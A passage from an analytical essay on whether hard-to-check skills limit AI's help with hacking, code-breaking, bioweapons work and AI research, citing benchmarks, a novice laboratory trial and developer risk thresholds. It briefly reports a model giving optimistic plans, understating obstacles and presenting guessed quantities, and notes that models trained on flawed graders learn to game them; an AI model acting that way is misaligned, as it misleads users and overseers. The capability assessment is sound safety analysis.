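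Choosing a target is also hard to score, because the right choice depends on what the attacker wants and on how victims and governments respond over the following months. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that GPT-5.5 could find bugs and write exploits but still struggled with the hardest part of hacking, "deciding".

OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" level of hacking capability comes close to including such judgement. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against a well-protected target when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached it. But AISI chose the network and the objective, which was to recover one particular secret. The models had to work out how to do this but did not have to decide which goal was worth pursuing, a choice that an attacker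 could also make for them.

Some checkable attacks are also still too difficult for AI models. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware, and each challenge has a definite security objective. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Unclear scoring is unlikely to be the reason, since those challenges also have definite objectives.

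Attacks have not yet increased in step with AI hacking skill, which is one sign that something still holds attackers back. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software companies were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, but that experts had not observed a corresponding rise in the exploitation of those flaws.

Restricted access to the best models could also explain the gap, as could stealth and choice of target. With OpenAI's normal safeguards switched on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym exploit, and AISI found that the best models anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking skill. Attackers may also need time to adopt new tools. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency whose chief gave the warning, expects the number of incidents to rise in the coming months.

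### Breaking codes

Some dangerous discoveries can be made without breaking into a network. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a report by the news site The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

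Finding such a weakness is more like doing mathematics than breaking into a system. Researchers can check the reasoning line by line and can often test a method on a smaller version of the code before trying it at full size. The model can do all of this on its own computers, with no defenders to avoid. Because the companies are withholding their methods, outsiders cannot tell whether the models had practised on similar problems or applied general mathematical skill. Either explanation would fit AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where results can also be strictly checked.

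The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. So part of the safety work was done before the danger appeared. Replacing the old algorithms in systems people already use is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, but many other organisations also have to switch, and AI cannot do all of that work for them.

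### Defenders can use verifiers too

A defender can use a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Companies have already found many more flaws in this way. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually published fewer than five a month. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability* reports that the company published 26 at once after scanning more than 130 of its products with AI models.

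Such searches do not always find much. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already checked their code with other AI tools. This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that repeated searches can eventually find all the flaws that models of a given strength can detect, although a stronger model might find more.

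Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing, which shows only that a program works on the inputs tried. A mathematical proof can rule out a certain kind of failure on every input it covers. A computer can check the proof, which makes writing such proofs an unusually good task for AI. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described how Claude wrote them for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. People had once spent 20 years of combined work verifying a single operating system core, seL4.

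The proofs cover only the properties people choose to state, and people still have to decide which ones are worth proving. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it does not rule out a stolen password or a badly configured network.

Much of the remaining defensive work has no such verifier. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that attackers can see whether an exploit works while defenders often have no clear sign of success. A defensive action can also cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, as when an update disables the staff's remote access. Chismon concludes that people still have to weigh each action, and that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

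AI can speed up the defensive work of finding flaws, writing patches and proving code correct about as readily as it speeds up attacks. But installing patches in working systems and responding to live intrusions still depend on human judgement, so attackers can gain time at those steps even if both sides have the same models.

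## Does laboratory work hold back AI help with biological weapons?

Laboratory work seems to hold back people who have never done it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks. This barrier protects much less against trained people, who already have the practical skill the novices lacked. They can use AI mainly for knowledge and design, where models now match or beat many experts.

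### Which parts give fast feedback?

Making and using a biological weapon takes knowledge, sometimes design work on a computer, laboratory work, and finally acquiring materials and releasing the weapon. Finding out whether an attempt worked takes much longer for some of these parts than for others.

| Part | How someone learns whether an attempt worked | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Compare the answer with one that experts have agreed on | Seconds |
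| Design, where measurements exist | Compare a prediction with those measurements | Minutes to hours |
| Design of something new | Make it and measure it | Days to weeks |
| Hands-on laboratory work | Do the work and test the product | Days to weeks |
| Acquisition and release | Try it, at the risk of arrest or of causing the harm itself | No safe test |

Developers can easily train and test a model on knowledge, but they can only partly check its design work. Two tests that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, show this. Both appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document on the model's abilities and risks that the company published when it released the model.

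In one test, a model receives a set of RNA sequences (strings of genetic code), each with a score from an experiment that isn't described to it. It must then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend two to three hours on it, and Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing. Over eight runs, the model's average beat at least three quarters of the people at design and nine tenths at prediction. In its best run, it predicted the scores better than any of them.

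In the other test, AI models predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 did better than a basic application of a specialised protein model.

A computer can score these predictions immediately because a laboratory has already made the measurements. No such measurements exist for a new sequence designed for a new purpose, so design falls into Greenblatt's middle tier, where developers can score a task in training but the model cannot easily check its own work. Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient.

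A developer could instead have a program judge new designs against a list of criteria, but such a program is easy to get wrong. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated biology tests partly for this reason. The grader may pass designs that would not work in a living cell and reject some that might. A model trained on those scores would learn to produce designs that pass the grader, much as the program that stored the three expected answers passed its test.

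Feedback is slowest in the laboratory. DeepSeek's mathematics training used more than five million scored attempts, while a person who finishes one laboratory experiment per working day completes about 250 a year. Laboratories can run many experiments at once, but each one uses up materials, and buying more computers doesn't make cells grow faster.

A release is unsafe to verify because a full test would cause the catastrophe. That limits how well an AI could learn this part by practice and how sure an attacker could be that a plan would work, though some attackers may not need to be sure.

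### What written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of multiple-choice virology questions with images. Experts averaged 22.1%. By that year the best models were already beating experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, which is one reason governments and AI companies began to worry about novices using AI to make biological weapons.

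Newer models score more than twice the expert average. On Anthropic's 2026 update of the test, Claude Opus 5 scored 55%, Mythos 5.1 58% and the older Mythos 5 59%. On the original version, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so a change in how Anthropic ran the test reversed their order. The test still shows that all these models know a lot of virology, but it is no longer much help in judging which of them would be more dangerous.

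Models that anyone can download have this knowledge too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the company's open-weight model, Beam, among the top scorers on virology knowledge. On a related test about pathogens, all 13 models compared beat the expert reference score of 31%, and Beam scored 61%. Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, but people who download a model can retrain it. Removing biology from the training data might be harder to undo, which a later section discusses.

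### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had received the same four hours of training in using AI, and staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

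The participants had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. They received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as time allowed.

The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial found no evidence of a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

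The estimate was this imprecise because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and biologists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results mostly favour AI, though not by much:

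- **Growing cells:** 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- **Partial progress:** The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA.
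- **All tasks combined:** A statistical model estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 86% probability that the effect was positive.

The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Its upper limit still suggests that models of that period did not triple a beginner's chance of completing a typical task.

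Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The laboratory was fully equipped, and participants did not have to buy materials, set anything up or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Other features made it harder, because participants could not work for longer than eight weeks, study at home or ask other people for help, as a determined person could.

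### Why high test scores did not produce laboratory success

Experts write the questions in a virology test and include the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details those are. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong or incomplete, or what to ask next. An expert using the same model can reject a bad suggestion and ask a more specific question.

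This problem remained a year later. When specialists tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, it tended to offer optimistic plans and understate practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of the quantities it gave turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to question its advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their later work.

Small failure rates also compound over a chain of steps. If a procedure has ten steps and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole procedure works about 35% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent.) A test that marks each question separately would give the same person 90%.

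Some skills are also hard to convey in words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful work looks like. The models could examine photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more conversation alone would probably not have solved the problem.

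However, beginners' lack of practical skill does not fully explain the results. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often contributed to failures by analysing genetic sequences incorrectly and choosing the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

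That failure came partly from computer-based analysis, where results can be checked quickly and models have since improved. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors of this kind. They also warn against treating their results as a worst case. The trial is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but it probably overstates how much laboratory work would hold back similar people using late-2026 models.

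### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

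Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This need not conflict with the trial, which found no significant help for much the same kind of person, because the two set different standards of proof. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data demonstrated a benefit, while Anthropic finds it difficult to say with confidence whether a model has passed CB-1 and applies the protections as a precaution. The models are also more than a year apart.

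The higher threshold depends more on judgement than on practical skill. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has rated a Claude model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The model rarely had new ideas, accepted weak questions as the user framed them, and overlooked how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit its use in "complex, open-ended, and difficult-to-verify research". Anthropic's reason for thinking that the danger from new weapons has not arrived is therefore close to the first premise of the hopeful argument.

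Anthropic is less confident in this view than it once was. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. It had given teams 16 hours to solve difficult biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists wrote the best one. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

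The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have led to a different decision. He expects somebody to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal such a sudden improvement in advance.

His doubt is reasonable, because the skills that separate CB-1 from CB-2 are as hard to test as they are to train. The decision depends on a few experts, who can disagree widely. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. If AI judgement in biology improved sharply, ratings that vary this much might not show it until well afterwards.

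### Could automation loosen the limit?

Robots could weaken the laboratory barrier in two ways. They could do the manual work for a beginner, since a machine that can follow written instructions does not need to learn the technique from a video. They could also give an AI system far more practice. A laboratory that runs hundreds of small experiments at once and sends the results straight back to the model would meet several of Wei and Karpathy's conditions for a trainable task.

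A model can benefit from such results only if it learns from earlier attempts. Anthropic tested this by giving models eight graded reports from an older model's attempts at the RNA task, along with more computing time. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, while three earlier models had improved on all but one measure. This test used a written record on a computer. In a laboratory, a model would also have to work out whether an attempt failed because the idea was bad or because a machine mishandled the sample.

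Automation would increase the number of attempts more than it would shorten each one. Cells would still need days to grow, and some steps couldn't start until others finished. Better design models could save more time, because more accurate predictions leave fewer candidates to make and test. The virus-shell test measures this kind of filtering, and models did well on it. But models learn to predict only properties that somebody has measured, and researchers can't safely measure at scale how a new organism would behave outside a laboratory.

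General-purpose robots would matter more to an attacker than a commercial laboratory would, because a person who owns a capable robot needs nobody's permission to use it. A company that runs experiments for customers can ask who they are and refuse suspicious orders. Outsiders find it difficult to judge progress in robotics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but this falls far short of showing that a model could run a biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues did not test automated equipment, and they caution that their results may not hold once people combine models with it.

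### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

There is a good case that laboratory work will keep holding back novices for some time. The trial gave people free materials, a working laboratory and unfiltered models, and about 95% of the AI group still failed to complete the central tasks. An actual attack would also require acquiring materials and releasing the agent, which the trial left out. Better text alone also seems unlikely to teach what people learned from watching videos and repeating the work.

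However, many people already have this training. A working biologist does not need an AI to explain how to grow cells, but might well need help with an unfamiliar specialty. Anthropic tested something similar with Mythos 5.1, though for a defensive purpose. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the teams that had one. The exercise was small and produced only written plans, but it suggests that AI can make up for much of the specialist knowledge that someone with general training lacks.

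Trained people have also tried to use AI for work that could be dangerous. Anthropic refused one request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more harmful, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Such research can also lead to better vaccines. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), quoting the New York Times, adds that the users in several such cases were scientists and that the company could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate. The cases therefore don't show that any of these users wanted a weapon.

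In response to the same incidents, Anthropic said it had been confident that its 2025 models were far from being able to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. It said it can no longer give that assurance for its current models and now restricts a much wider range of biology questions.

Laboratory work therefore delays some people much more than others. It may keep a novice from succeeding for years, or until capable robots become cheap. A trained team still has to wait for experiments to run, but it could have done that part of the work before AI existed. Such a team is still limited by a lack of specialist judgement, which Anthropic finds its models also lack, unless it can recruit people who have it, as a later section discusses.

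Even the delay for novices adds less safety than it seems to, because defenders also depend on physical work. Better AI design models can suggest more candidates for a vaccine or treatment, but they do little to shorten clinical trials. The delay helps defenders most if they use it to prepare protection that works against many diseases and is ready before an attack, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks.

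## How far can AI research speed up without good research taste?

AI researchers work mostly on computers and get many results within minutes, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. People still choose most research directions because the models are weaker at research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. Taste is hard to verify, but if AI research can speed up greatly without it, other dangerous skills may arrive sooner, including some that seem far off because they are hard to verify.

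### Which parts of AI research are easy to check?

In an April 2026 article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorts AI research tasks by how easily an AI can check the result and how much they depend on new ideas. The easiest task to check is turning a precise description of an experiment into fast code, because an AI can compare the fast version with a slow one known to be correct and adjust it until the outputs match. Building internal software tools with clear requirements is similar, as is running small experiments with an easy-to-run benchmark, such as trying out different instructions for a model.

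Most research at AI companies is harder to check. Some of it needs expensive experiments, and some needs taste to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the results. Greenblatt is unsure how to classify building training environments, because it isn't easy to tell whether an environment is sound and he doesn't know how much harm many flawed ones would do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides AI development into engineering and research. Both include some tasks that are easy to verify and some that are hard to verify. For example, running an experiment someone else has specified is research but is often checkable, while deciding what an engineering team should build next quarter takes judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing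 goals, in engineering as well as research.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how fast Claude has improved at AI research tasks whose results are easy to check. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

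### Greenblatt's estimates and trials

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on checkable software tasks that need few new ideas, assuming the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost. He put this at roughly 20 times the models' horizon on METR's task set, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about 4 times.

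Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Greenblatt's estimate for checkable projects was twenty times METR's figure, which would be six working weeks. He also thought the horizon was two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Together, his estimates imply a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on checkable projects than on typical tasks inside those companies.

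He based these figures partly on his own trials, in which he gave AI models large projects and a program to coordinate their work:

- **Software:** He chose two checkable projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of combined work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project it came close to a large commercial program in some respects, but with bugs and missing features. The AI often chose poor priorities and stopped too early, and the code was of low quality.
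- **AI research:** He asked for improvements to something that experts had already optimised well. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was not very good at finding ideas, choosing among them or dividing its time. It mostly made small adjustments and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.
- **Safety research:** On small, fairly well-specified projects, the AI completed pieces of work that would take a person a day to a few weeks. Its main weakness was judgement, since it sometimes considered a result good when it wasn't. Greenblatt partly made up for this by having it do the work far more thoroughly than a person would need to.

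The second trial is especially informative because the AI research task was also easy to check. The AI could measure every attempt but still made much less progress than on the software projects, probably because further gains needed better ideas. The evidence is limited because Greenblatt ran only a few projects and did not disclose exactly what they were.

After these trials, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to about 26%. He counts research as fully automated if firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave a 30% chance to a weaker milestone, at which a company would be better off losing its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

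Progress may have outpaced even this faster forecast. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below what METR then estimated for Anthropic.

### How much faster is AI research now?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

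Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR settled on about 2 and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

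Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but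 readers cannot see whether or how it examined research taste.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though it based this on what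 it expected from future models.

The doubling also applies mainly to checkable skills. The index consists of benchmarks, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models' programming twice as fast while their judgement improves at the old rate. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for tracking this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

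### What Anthropic's figures on code and research mean

Anthropic's figures on its own work suggest even larger changes, but they are less direct evidence of faster research. Code is only one part of research, and a company can greatly increase its code output without learning much more. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In an October securities filing, the company reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September.

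Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. It proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, that AI developers should make this figure public, along with several others. The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that work was.

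The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. The 26% for August, mentioned earlier, is the share of work that Claude led while people only supervised, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so they may all misjudge what counts as leading a task in the same way. A constant bias would distort the 26% more than the rise from under 1%, as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way. The figure also doesn't show which work Claude leads, which is a bigger problem for judging research taste. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making any of the decisions about which experiments should get the most computing power.

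Staff opinions are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

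Controlled experiments are difficult too. In METR's trial from early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought developers were probably working faster with AI than in early 2025, but its follow-up study gave only very weak evidence of how much. METR had lowered the pay, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

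### How can anyone measure research taste?

Developers can test part of a model's research taste by describing two ideas that researchers have already tried, hiding the results, and asking the model which worked better. They can score the answer in seconds. They could use old papers for training as well as testing, although a model might recall the results instead of predicting them. The method also leaves out an important part of taste, which is coming up with ideas and deciding which are worth an experiment.

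A more demanding test would give a model a fixed computing budget, let it decide which experiments to run, and score it on what it achieved by the end. This would test how well the model chooses ideas, divides resources and interprets results, but every attempt would use up the whole budget. Greenblatt's AI research trial was an informal version of this test. He had noticed before that Opus 4.5 spent too little on experiments, while Opus 4.6 tended to spend too much.

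Anthropic built a test from 129 moments in real research sessions, held between January and March 2026, when a researcher working with Claude took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's or the person's next step was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

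Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that Claude has better taste than its researchers. The company ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, and the models won about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind of moment is, but if they were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall.

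The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the AI's suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led, while it knew where the person's choice had led. It may therefore have preferred suggestions that merely sounded sensible. The sessions also involved problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, where choosing a good next step is a smaller decision than choosing a research direction for the next six months.

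Forecasters sometimes estimate AI's research taste indirectly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress many times and kept only the runs that reproduced METR's estimate of the acceleration. In the middle run, AI in September 2026 had the taste of a median researcher. This result is inferred from the acceleration, so the inference fails if the acceleration has a different cause.

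### Are fast engineers with mediocre taste enough?

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run 20 large experiments a month, and one idea in ten works. It gets two successes a month. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the laboratory still gets two, because it can't run more experiments. A team with the same computing power but better research taste, whose ideas work one time in five, would get four.

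Now suppose AI can also run 1,000 small trials, and only 2% of its ideas are good. If the small trials reliably identify the good ideas, the laboratory can fill all 20 of its large experiments with them. If the small trials don't help predict what works at full size, the laboratory will average less than one success every two months. (These numbers are invented.) So AI can make up for mediocre taste by trying more ideas, as long as small experiments predict the results of large ones.

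Greenblatt thinks very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would speed up AI progress a lot because, as he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that does not depend on clever ideas. In April he thought AI might resemble such engineers after moderate improvements in taste. People would still supply ideas and some judgement, while AI ran large parts of a project alone, perhaps doing what would be months of human work.

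Anthropic makes a similar argument from history. Inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

The opposing argument is that full-scale experiments remain scarce. Greenblatt accepts much of this. He writes that using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts would effectively require taste at least as good as theirs, which in April he thought was several years away at the current rate of progress. But he expects that AI may not need taste that good to speed up research greatly, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much progress a company can make while wasting some of its experiments.

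Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem and a score for measuring progress. Two people had closed about 23% of a performance gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

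In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a July note for METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much this could increase research output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, then in a standard economic model research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code. Under these assumptions, 8 times the code gives about 2.8 times the research.

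If code could not substitute for other work at all, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output, even if coding took no time. They would then need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase in code therefore seems to count against a strict bottleneck, provided that the extra code is as useful as the old, though some of it probably isn't. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that staff now use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. A commenter on Kwa's note added that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

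Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, reasons in the other direction, from the pace of progress to the speed of researchers. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

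Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, a two- to threefold improvement requires the work to go 4 to 9 times faster. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the work would have to go roughly 10 times faster. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of 12 times.

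By this reasoning, costly experiments already hold AI research back a great deal, since making researchers' work ten times faster only doubles overall progress. Cotra's tenfold figure also leaves little time for slow human judgement. By Amdahl's law, researchers cannot work ten times faster overall if more than a tenth of their old work still takes as long as before. Choosing directions may have taken less than a tenth of their time, and Anthropic suggests that it is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it took more, either AI must be speeding up judgement too, or the tenfold estimate is too high.

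Anthropic reports some signs of human bottlenecks. Code review has become one, and staff now have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. This makes research taste more important for choosing among them, unless the company can test most of the ideas with little time and compute.

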